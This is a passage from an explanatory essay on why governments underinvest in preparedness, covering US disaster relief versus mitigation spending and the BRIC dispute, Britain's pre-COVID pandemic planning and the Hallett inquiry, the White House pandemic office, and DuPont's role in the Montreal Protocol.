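This figure is often quoted without its margin of error, which runs from about $3 to about $27 given the standard error of the 0.105. The $15 is also probably too high, because the calculation applies the 0.105 per cent to damage in the whole country, although about two-thirds of the county records show no preparedness spending, and a 1 per cent increase would add nothing in those cases. Healy and Malhotra add that the figure is an average, and that the best project the government has not yet funded would return somewhat less.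 Even $3 for each dollar would still be a good investment.

### What a president would do with another $1 million

Suppose a president who cares only about re-election has $1 million left to spend. At the average cost per vote, spending it on disaster relief would gain about 37 votes and give victims $1 million. Preparedness would save the public about $15 million but gain no votes. The president would therefore choose relief, at a net cost to the public of about $14 million, or roughly $380,000 per vote gained.

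A president can gain more votes from the same spending by choosing where it goes. Because the model is logarithmic, the first dollars spent in a county have the largest effect. Suppose a county with 100,000 people and 40,000 voters has received $1 of relief per person. Another $1 million raises this to $11 per person. In the model, this adds 0.81 percentage points, or about 325 votes. For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

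A president has no such incentive to spend on preparedness, even if it works. In the model, its benefits arrive in the next cycle, after the election and perhaps under a successor. Disaster damage also had no clear effect on the vote, so a president could not count on winning votes by reducing it. The return on preparedness does not affect the president's choice, which would be the same even if each dollar saved $100.

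Presidents have motives besides winning votes, and the law limits where they can send relief. Relief also does not always win votes. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the Republicans lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the mishandled early response rather than the money that followed.

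### Are voters short-sighted?

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic in a narrow sense. Voters were not simply forgetting earlier spending, since spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. The whole effect of relief spending came from direct payments to individuals, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, won no votes. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward a payment for, say, raising a house above flood level.

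At least four explanations would fit these results, and they call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Why preparedness wins no votes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Voters prefer money now to larger savings later | Protect the budget from electoral pressure |
| Ignorance of benefits | Voters underestimate how much damage it prevents | Publish credible estimates of avoided damage |
| Invisibility of results | Voters would reward it but do not notice it | Make projects, and the people who funded them, easier to see |
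| Misreading by politicians | Politicians wrongly think voters do not care, so they neither fund nor advertise it | Show politicians what their voters want |

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Without any prompting, the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government does. The most patient respondents gave only about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient. Their support for a flood-control dam was also higher, by about 6 or 7 points on a 100-point scale.

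Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster did not consistently value preparedness more than others did, whether exposure was measured by respondents' own reports or by county records of damage and injuries. This gives less reason to expect that more frequent disasters will eventually create the political will to prepare. Disasters may still have a short-lived effect that a single survey would miss. Late in 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent put flood protection first, although the two surveys asked different questions.

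Information about the benefits of preparedness increased support for it. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of their respondents that experts think preparedness strongly reduces damage, and that more of it could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than the group that read no such message, which averaged $44 million. The effect is modest for so dramatic a claim, and nobody checked whether it lasted. The price of a project had a similarly small effect, as support for the dam was less than 5 points higher among people who read that it would cost $2 million than among those who read $14 million. Ignorance therefore explains part of the problem, but correcting it would not change opinion greatly.

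### Support that politicians do not see

The strongest case against the view that voters are short-sighted comes from Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 per cent said disaster prevention should have priority, and 20 per cent said relief should. Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents still preferred prevention after reading arguments for relief, and the preference persisted in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent.

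They then asked respondents to imagine a governor seeking re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or on relief, and in others the governor had declined to. Extra spending on prevention improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points when the governor spent more on prevention and by 1.5 points when the governor spent more on relief.

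These results are compatible with those of Healy and Malhotra, who measured votes rather than opinions. Every survey respondent read what the governor had done, but in a real election few people know who paid for a levee, while families who receive relief cheques know about them. Relief recipients are also a concentrated interest, so a president can win their votes even if most of the country would rather have spent the money on prevention. A survey of people who are not waiting for a cheque will hardly detect this effect.

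Gilens and colleagues looked beyond surveys to state ballot measures on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the 11 that legislatures had put on general-election ballots (82 per cent), against 75 per cent of legislative referendums of all kinds. With so few measures, one more defeat would have reversed the comparison. Several also funded the work with bonds, which spread the cost over later years, so approving them required little patience.

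Project Impact, a federal disaster programme from the late 1990s, gives some support to the idea that visibility matters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the party in these counties than elsewhere. They could not rule out that other differences between the counties explained the result, which they call only suggestive. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of the Nisqually earthquake. The programme was later credited with reducing the earthquake's damage.

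The fourth explanation comes from research published in 2022 by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who told voters what their state spent on disasters and what past disasters had cost it. According to a summary by Gilens and colleagues, respondents on average wanted about six times as much spending on both preparedness and relief. State legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, concludes that legislators could improve their chances of re-election by acting on this support.

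That advice may be too hopeful. Legislators also gave more weight to public support for relief than for preparedness, so better polling would correct only part of the bias. Legislators who misjudge opinion may still predict correctly how people will vote, if voters who favour preparedness do not notice when they get it. Of the four explanations, the invisibility of preparedness fits the evidence best, because it explains both the survey results and the votes. Impatience and ignorance have measurable but small effects.

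### The attempt to end BRIC

Congress has tried the first remedy, a protected budget. A 2018 law lets the president set aside part of the federal disaster fund for mitigation, or work that reduces future damage. FEMA used the money to start Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which awards grants to states, tribes and local governments, and Congress later added $1 billion over five years. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) reports that applicants requested $15.7 billion in the first four rounds, when $4.8 billion was available. Local officials wanted such projects, at least when the federal government paid most of the cost.

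BRIC was slow, which made its results even harder to see. After five years there was very little finished work for voters to notice or politicians to open. By March 2025 FEMA had reimbursed only $62 million and closed 37 projects, according to an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, as described in the Bureaucracy Times blog post *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026).

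On 4 April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC, which it called wasteful and ineffective. It cancelled the next round and said it would drop earlier projects that had not received their money. In May it told Congress that it had made funds set aside for BRIC available within the general disaster fund, which pays for relief. Twenty states sued in July. FEMA's acting head then declared that the agency had not ended the programme, "contrary to publicity otherwise".

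In August a federal judge, Richard Stearns, barred the government from spending BRIC money on anything else while the case continued. In December he ruled the termination unlawful. FEMA promised to comply but gave no timetable, and in February 2026 the states went back to court. On 6 March Stearns gave the agency 21 days to invite new applications. FEMA (2026) described its next steps as returning BRIC to its "original, statutory intent", and on 25 March it opened a $1 billion round with a deadline in July. It had made no new awards for eleven months. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) reports that communities were meanwhile scaling back projects they had planned for years.

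By late 2026 FEMA was releasing disaster money again. Lawrence (2026), in *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*, reports that the agency was offering $400 million to reduce flooding and had awarded nearly $900 million for recovery and mitigation, while shifting responsibility to local governments. In November FEMA approved more than $187 million for North Carolina, including some BRIC projects, according to WWAY's *FEMA approves more than $187 Million for North Carolina toward hazard mitigation* (2026). The $900 million and the North Carolina total both combine mitigation with recovery, so neither shows how much BRIC funding has resumed.

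Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that a president seeking votes would move money from preparedness to relief. But the Constitution bars Donald Trump from another term, and his administration had said it wanted to reduce FEMA's role, so electoral incentives are at best part of the explanation for the shift. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* found that FEMA had approved no new mitigation funding since March 2025 except for earmarks, the projects that individual members of Congress request by name. This exception fits electoral incentives better, because members can claim credit for an earmark in a way that nobody can for a competitive grant, although Congress's instructions also leave FEMA less room to refuse an earmark.

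The law partly worked as a commitment device. It gave the states grounds to sue and stopped FEMA from closing the programme by announcement alone. But the programme still went nearly a year without awards, and the December ruling neither requires FEMA to fund any particular project nor stops it from replacing BRIC with a different mitigation programme.

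## Britain's pandemic planning before COVID-19

From 2005, British governments ranked an influenza pandemic as the most serious civil emergency the country faced, and they wrote plans for one. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison, placed Britain second in the world for preparedness, behind the United States. By June 2023 the UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19.

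In *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that its emergency planning had failed its citizens. The Inquiry, chaired by the former Court of Appeal judge Heather Hallett, can legally compel evidence. For this report, it obtained more than 200 witness statements and judged over 18,000 documents relevant. The case is a useful test of limited attention because officials told a new health secretary about the risk on his first day. Lobbying is an unlikely explanation for the weak plans, since no industry had an obvious interest in keeping them weak.

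### A plan for coping with influenza

Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from November 2011. The Department of Health wrote it after the swine flu pandemic of 2009 to 2010, which officially killed 457 people in the UK, and did not update it before COVID-19 arrived. Planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die if there was no effective treatment. For the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020, that means

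67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Hallett points out that when officials called Britain well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, and that they had no plan to prevent them.

Planners accepted such numbers because they thought a new influenza virus would spread whatever the government did. They expected ministers to rely on voluntary compliance with advice and to encourage healthy people to carry on as normal. Hallett distinguishes two alternatives, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation uses limited measures to delay and flatten the peak so that hospitals can treat more of the sick, though a similar number of people eventually catch the disease. Suppression uses stronger measures to make infections fall. The 2011 strategy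 described the effect of mitigation as uncertain and left out suppression. So when ministers ordered people to stay at home in March 2020, the government had not studied the costs of doing so.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" did more harm than planning for influenza rather than coronaviruses. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials had paid too little attention to stopping a pandemic but also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

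### Two scenarios with a gap between them

The Cabinet Office's national risk assessments had the same weakness. For each kind of emergency, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event to plan against. They had only two for infectious disease, and the 2019 versions differed enormously from each other.

| | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
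|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of countermeasures | Left out, as too hard to predict | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

Neither scenario gave planners a reason to build a large system for testing and contact tracing. In the first, the virus would spread too widely for tracing to help, and in the second, a small team could do the work. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2024) reports that Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, told Hallett that the agency had planned for tests in "the few hundreds". COVID-19 spread as widely as influenza but required the tracing that planners had associated with small outbreaks.

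Both scenarios drew heavily on past outbreaks. Officials based the smaller one on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and nobody in Britain. In 2013 the government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens had said that another outbreak of that kind was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The health department nevertheless made SARS its only model for a new non-influenza disease.

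A single worst case also gave ministers a confusing picture of influenza. Hancock's first briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and gave 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case. By the Inquiry's estimates, those three pandemics killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in Britain, an average of about 90,000. The briefing therefore combined the probability of any pandemic with the death toll of one far worse than any of those three. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, had warned in 2010 that people might mistake a worst case for a prediction.

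Several scenarios would have made the range clearer, but Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to write them. Relying on one influenza plan that seemed adaptable enough for other diseases is close to what Simon called satisficing. Looking further would have taken staff the unit did not have.

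### Exercise Cygnus and no-deal Brexit

In October 2016 about 950 people from central and local government, the health service and other bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic in its seventh week. The government had postponed it from 2014 because of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a pandemic that severe, and they listed 22 detailed lessons. In 2017 the Cabinet Office and the health department set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to improve the country's preparedness.

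From late 2018 the government moved many of its emergency planners to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The readiness board stopped meeting for about a year. When officials reviewed progress in June 2020, they had finished work on eight of the 22 lessons.

Yellowhammer is good evidence that attention was scarce. The same small group of specialists planned for both a pandemic and a no-deal Brexit, and the risk with a deadline took priority. But two years had passed between Cygnus and the diversion of staff to Yellowhammer, so Brexit cannot account for all the unfinished work. Ministers told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had helped in 2020, because it had trained staff and taught the health department how medicines reached Britain.

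Implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not necessarily have prepared Britain for COVID-19. The exercise tested how the country would cope with a virus that had already spread throughout it, so it could not reveal the lack of mass testing. Some of the follow-up work was still useful, including a draft emergency bill on which ministers based the Coronavirus Act 2020. A smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, was more relevant to COVID-19 because it simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, and participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing. The government did not publish the report on either exercise until after the pandemic had begun, which spared it questions from Parliament and the press about the work it had not done.

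### Many bodies, and one department in the lead

Hallett calls the institutions responsible for emergency planning "labyrinthine". Public Health England alone had at least nine teams supporting its preparedness work, on subjects from mathematical modelling to insect-borne disease, and the government ran two influenza boards. Hallett found that the health department had not ensured that these groups together provided a permanent capacity for a large-scale response. Britain first gained that capacity with the UK Health Security Agency in October 2021.

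According to successive risk assessments between 2008 and 2019, the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, the government could not produce one. She received only interim plans from two health agencies, one for SARS written in 2003 and one for MERS written in 2014, and she doubts that a national plan ever existed. With so many bodies involved, each could easily have assumed that another had written it.

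Under the lead-department model, one department prepares for each risk on behalf of the whole government. This works for emergencies within that department's field, but a pandemic affects the work of many departments. The health department could not order the Home Office to build health facilities at the border or settle a disagreement with the Treasury about paying people to stay at home. It was also not well placed to weigh infections against lost schooling. In 2022 a government review found that departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility in unfamiliar crises and that the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. Ministers could have resolved such conflicts in a committee on threats and hazards, but the government had abolished it before the pandemic.

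Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all adopted the 2011 strategy and largely copied the UK's risk assessments, so they shared the UK government's mistakes. Devolution might otherwise have provided a check, since each runs its own health service.

### Groupthink, and warnings that people did give

Hallett attributes much of the failure to groupthink. As Dunton summarises it, the Cabinet Office, the health department and the devolved administrations had wrongly agreed that Britain was well prepared, that preparing for influenza was enough, and that they did not need to consider measures such as lockdowns in advance. Some witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron, thought groupthink was part of the problem, but Jenny Harries, then head of the UK Health Security Agency, disagreed.

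The term fits only some of the evidence, because several senior advisers put their doubts in writing. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Cameron in October 2013 that risk assessments should do more to guide prevention. He made similar points to officials twice in 2014 and later said that he had begun "to sound like a broken record". In 2017 a board overseeing the next assessment called it "admirable" to include prevention, but worried that doing so would make the document less agile. Walport's successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond in July 2019 that the method did not properly capture how one risk can set off another. Hammond agreed to explore the matter six months before the pandemic arrived.

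These advisers spoke up, and the people they wrote to often agreed with them, but nobody was required to act on the advice or explain publicly why they had not. Experts throughout the Western world were looking at the same history and reaching the same conclusion, which may explain the consensus on influenza better than social pressure does.

Hallett also faults ministers for not challenging what officials and advisers told them. She acknowledges that many ministers had no training in emergencies and that advisers gave them too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options. They would have struggled to ask the right questions. Frequent changes of ministers and officials made this harder, although Jeremy Hunt was health secretary for nearly six years and told the Inquiry that he, too, now thought the doctrine mistaken. Electoral incentives probably contributed, since voters seldom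 reward preparedness, but Hallett offers no direct evidence that ministers were thinking about votes.

### How much of this is hindsight

Several witnesses and government departments called COVID-19 a "black swan", a catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Her criticisms of worst-case scenarios, neglected prevention and knock-on effects do not depend on hindsight, since Hine, Walport and Vallance had all made them before 2020.

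Hallett's finding that Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic is easier to dispute. SARS had killed nobody in Britain and MERS had killed three people, while influenza had caused every respiratory pandemic since 1918. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. If a severe influenza virus had arrived in 2020, people might now praise the planners for their foresight, although some people would still have died because Britain had no plan for prevention.

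South Korea shows that a government could have done better with what people knew before 2020. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, it reformed its disease-control system and set up a way to approve new tests quickly, and it used both in early 2020. But both countries had prepared for the last disease that hit them, which was swine flu in Britain and MERS in South Korea, and MERS happened to resemble COVID-19.

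Nobody can say with confidence how many lives better planning would have saved. Hallett writes only that Britain might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost. Politicians have also had reasons to make the earlier plans sound worse than they were. Hancock, for example, had been in charge of the strategy for eighteen months when the virus appeared. NHS Providers' *Summary of Covid-19 Inquiry statement by the Chancellor* (2025) reports that Pat McFadden, a minister in the Labour government elected in 2024, told Parliament there had been no preparation for a pandemic. McFadden's claim goes further than Hallett's and is about the record of his party's opponents.

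### Ten recommendations and what followed

Public health experts often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. In its panic over COVID-19, Britain went from an agency that had planned for a few hundred tests to a testing and tracing programme with a two-year budget of £37 billion. The friction model predicts this kind of sudden, large change after a long period of neglect.

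Hallett made ten recommendations, many of which would make preparedness harder to neglect. Governments should hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six. They should use "red teams", groups of outsiders who look for faults in official plans and advice. The Cabinet Office should replace lead departments in preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of government. An independent statutory body should advise ministers on preparedness.

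Red teams would help most where insiders are afraid to disagree or have not noticed a problem. They would help less with someone like Walport, who disagreed openly but made little difference. Publication deadlines address his problem more directly, because Parliament, journalists and bereaved families could see which lessons had not been acted on. If this rule had applied to Cygnus, ministers would have had to publish an action plan by April 2017.

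In its January 2025 response, the government promised a national exercise, more training for emergency planners and a stronger role for the Cabinet Office, but it did not commit to creating the statutory body. The exercise, called Pegasus, took place in stages in autumn 2025 and was the first on a national scale since Cygnus nine years earlier. The organisers chose an invented enterovirus, so participants could not simply reuse a plan for influenza or COVID-19.

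By late 2026 there was more evidence that the government had reported on its progress than that it had achieved results. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) lists the first recommendation as closed in June 2025. That recommendation called for a simpler structure under one senior ministerial committee. Hallett had also asked the committee to cut the number of subordinate groups by July 2026, so the Cabinet Office either finished more than a year early or closed the recommendation before all the work was done. Ministers sent Parliament another update in January 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public progress dashboard, which officials redesigned in November 2026.

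Governments assess their own progress in these updates. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* announced a separate assessment in September 2026. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) also monitors progress and asks for a response to each report within six months, but it expects to publish its last reports in the first half of 2027. An independent statutory body could continue this monitoring after that.

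### The White House pandemic office

The United States has tried to break the cycle by law. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the Obama administration set up a pandemic team within the National Security Council, and the first Trump administration merged it into another team in 2018. In 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which future presidents would have a legal duty to maintain.

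The office had about 20 staff, according to Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, or 15 at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. It coordinated the federal response to bird flu until Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Think Global Health reports that everyone had left by the end of June and that the administration had made no move to appoint a director. The office stayed empty for a year. In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and a record measles outbreak in the United States, the White House put one official, Sara Brenner, in charge. Less than five months later, the health secretary made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to Gardner's (2026) *Sara Brenner again tapped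 to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. The office's only known health official then had another full-time job.

Creating an office by statute therefore did not keep attention on the risk. The states that sued over BRIC stood to lose grants, but an office that coordinates other agencies has no claimants like these, so a president can leave it unstaffed with little fear of a lawsuit.

Inattention explains the office's revival better than it explains its closure. Brenner was appointed when several outbreaks were in the news, but the office had emptied while bird flu was still spreading. The White House told NOTUS that three of its councils share the work, and it condemned the Biden administration's "prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates". The White House seems to have seen the office partly as the product of a policy it opposed.

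Staff passed their outbreak playbook to the National Security Council, though former officials did not know how closely anyone was following it. Work on new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous stalled. Trump ordered the rules within 180 days in 2025, but the White House had not issued them a year later. One former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible. NOTUS relied mainly on former officials, most of them anonymous, who may overrate the office's importance.

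The body Hallett proposes would be independent of ministers, whereas the American office is part of the White House and depends on the president for its staff. Independence would make it harder for a government to remove the British body's staff unnoticed, but ministers could still underfund it or ignore its advice.

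## Industry lobbying on ozone and on carbon in the United States

No industry had much to lose from better pandemic planning. Limits on carbon dioxide and on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer, threatened the sales of large companies, so they are a better test of what lobbying can do. In both cases, useful products release gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time and harm people far from the source. Yet the US government led the negotiations for a treaty on CFCs in 1987, while a bill to cap carbon emissions failed in the Senate in 2010.

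### DuPont and the first ozone scare

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer.

The American chemical company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, which it helped to fund. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. It also promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant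 threat.

DuPont lost this first dispute. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other consumer companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 federal agencies banned most of them nationally. Millions of consumers had defeated a concentrated interest, which Olson's theory would not predict, but they hardly had to organise because they could buy a different deodorant.

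The public then lost interest, although factories went on using CFCs in refrigerators, foams and electronics. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate those uses too, and DuPont helped to set up a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the group was needed. The National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation anyway. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

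### Manufactured doubt

Companies can delay regulation by making the science look less certain than it is, a practice critics call manufactured doubt. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces the practice to the tobacco industry, where a 1969 company memo stated that "doubt is our product".

Sources disagree about whether DuPont did the same. Smith (1998) compares its public denials before 1986 with those of several oil companies about the greenhouse effect in the 1990s. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* points out that the Alliance was still calling the science too uncertain in 1986. DuPont argued that the theory predicted only gradual losses and that measurements showed no lasting change in total ozone, so there was time to find out more. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 1982, when official forecasts of ozone loss were falling. DuPont's decision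 to stop work on substitutes is harder to defend, because that work would have made a ban cheaper if the theory turned out to be right.

Industry's record on climate is worse than its record on ozone. In a 1995 draft paper for the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of oil, coal and car companies, a Mobil scientist wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established. The coalition continued to stress uncertainty in public. DuPont's own scientists, by contrast, led the company to change its policy on ozone.

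### Why DuPont accepted international limits

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. No model had predicted it, and for two years scientists argued over whether chlorine or natural causes were responsible. Meanwhile, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had used a lawsuit to press the EPA to decide whether to regulate CFCs further.

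In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also thought that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Senior managers accepted the advice, and in September DuPont announced its support for an international limit.

DuPont also stood to make money. Since the aerosol ban, US producers had owned more factories than they needed, and the two main CFCs earned little. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But nobody would pay that price while CFCs were still on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on government restrictions on CFCs. Customers could afford the increase because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of their products. If a refrigerator contained $2 worth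 of CFCs, a tenfold price rise would add $18 to an appliance that cost several hundred dollars. An international limit would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

DuPont has always said that it followed the science, while Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. The timing supports a mixture of both explanations. Profits had been poor since the late 1970s, and DuPont had identified possible substitutes by then, yet it fought regulation for several more years. By 1986, however, the evidence of harm had grown stronger and the EPA had become more likely to act. The prospect of profitable substitutes explains why DuPont responded by supporting a treaty rather than fighting harder.

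DuPont's later decision to stop making CFCs altogether followed a similar course. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Within three weeks an international panel that included McFarland had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year. That was roughly 2 per cent of its revenue, so DuPont could give up CFCs far more easily than an oil company could give up oil.

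### What the treaty required

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989 and required cuts of 20 per cent from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which made it costly to stay out and prevented producers from escaping the limits by moving to a country that had not joined.

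The Montreal Protocol was easy to strengthen because a two-thirds majority of members could speed up the cuts for chemicals it already covered, and the change would bind everyone without going back to national parliaments. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. They also set up the Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries, which had argued that industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs and should pay to solve the problem.

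DuPont influenced these terms but did not dictate them. It had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years and the EPA had wanted ten; the halving agreed in 1987 was closer to DuPont's position. DuPont also avoided any duty to license its technology to competitors in developing countries. Congress then acted against the company's interests by taxing the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce, and by setting an end date for HCFCs, the substitutes DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of demand.

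### Rival explanations of the treaty

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a simpler explanation, that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol because officials believed its benefits to the country would far exceed its costs. He contrasts that treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required rich countries to limit greenhouse gas emissions and which the United States never ratified. The ozone estimates below come from the EPA, as the economist Scott Barrett tabulated them in 2003, and the Kyoto estimate from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

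| Policy | Benefit to the US ($ billion) | Cost to the US ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same CFC cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol, all members comply | 12 | 325 |

Most of the ozone benefit comes from avoided skin cancer deaths, many of them in the distant future, so its size depends on the discount rate and the value assigned to a life. But the United States would still have gained by cutting CFCs on its own, even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits sixtyfold.

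The cost-benefit ratio is more compatible with the industry explanation than it seems, because the cost was as low as $21 billion only if companies could make affordable substitutes. A good ratio is also not enough to get a policy adopted. Congress underfunds preparedness for natural disasters even though its ratio is good too. Sunstein concedes that interest groups can override a national calculation. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough for such comparisons and suggests that governments had other motives.

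Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain took the opposite positions to the United States, resisting limits on CFCs but supporting limits on greenhouse gases. The position of British industry can explain the resistance. Europe had not banned CFC aerosols, and the main British producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, was still selling CFCs for them. Its managers also suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. A lack of visible evidence cannot explain the resistance, because British scientists had discovered the ozone hole. But Britain has less sunshine than much of the United States, and its officials may have expected smaller health benefits from limiting CFCs, so the comparison does not rule out Sunstein's explanation.

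The ozone hole probably mattered most for the timing of the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger, since a "hole" attracted public attention that a gradual decline in ozone never had. Negotiators signed the treaty before scientists had established what caused the hole. The reaction looks like an effect of limited attention, although experts also had good reason to react, because the hole was new and alarming information.

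Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the business, which made an agreement easier to reach, and all of them could expect to profit from substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the politics, the science and the economic incentives were all necessary for the treaty. One successful case cannot prove that, but the economic incentives are the clearest difference between the treaty and the attempts to limit carbon.

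### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for the next three years, $335 million of it left over from earlier contributions.

In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong polar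 winds. That hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

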